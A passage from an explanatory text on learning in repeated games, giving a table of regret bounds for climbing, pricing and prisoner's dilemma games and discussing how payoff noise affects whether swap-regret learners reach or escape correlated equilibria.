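| Climbing game, all cells random | 5,000 | 3.4 | Both always play c | 1 |
| Pricing, noise up to ±0.1 | 2 million | 0.057 | Both always charge $0.80 | 0.064 |
| Pricing, noise up to ±10 | 2 million | 1.3 | Both always charge $0.80 | 0.064 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, fixed payoffs | 200 | 2.4 cents | Both always cooperate | 7 cents |
| Prisoner's dilemma, random payoffs | 200 | 14 cents | Both always cooperate | 7 cents |

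The bound rules out an outcome only when it is smaller than the outcome's regret. It rules out the wrong outcome in the two games with little or no noise, though only narrowly in the pricing game. In the noisy games, the players could have stayed at the wrong outcome for the whole experiment without violating the bound. Noise widens the range of payoffs, from 17 cents to a dollar in the prisoner's dilemma, which multiplies the number of rounds needed to reach the same bound by about 35.

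The pricing game and the one-time prisoner's dilemma each have only one CE, so noise can change only how long learners with low swap regret take to reach it. The climbing game has several CEs. By the same formula, about 56,000 rounds would rule out both players always choosing c, but (b, b) is an equilibrium and can persist indefinitely, so noise can permanently affect whether the players get 7 or 11.
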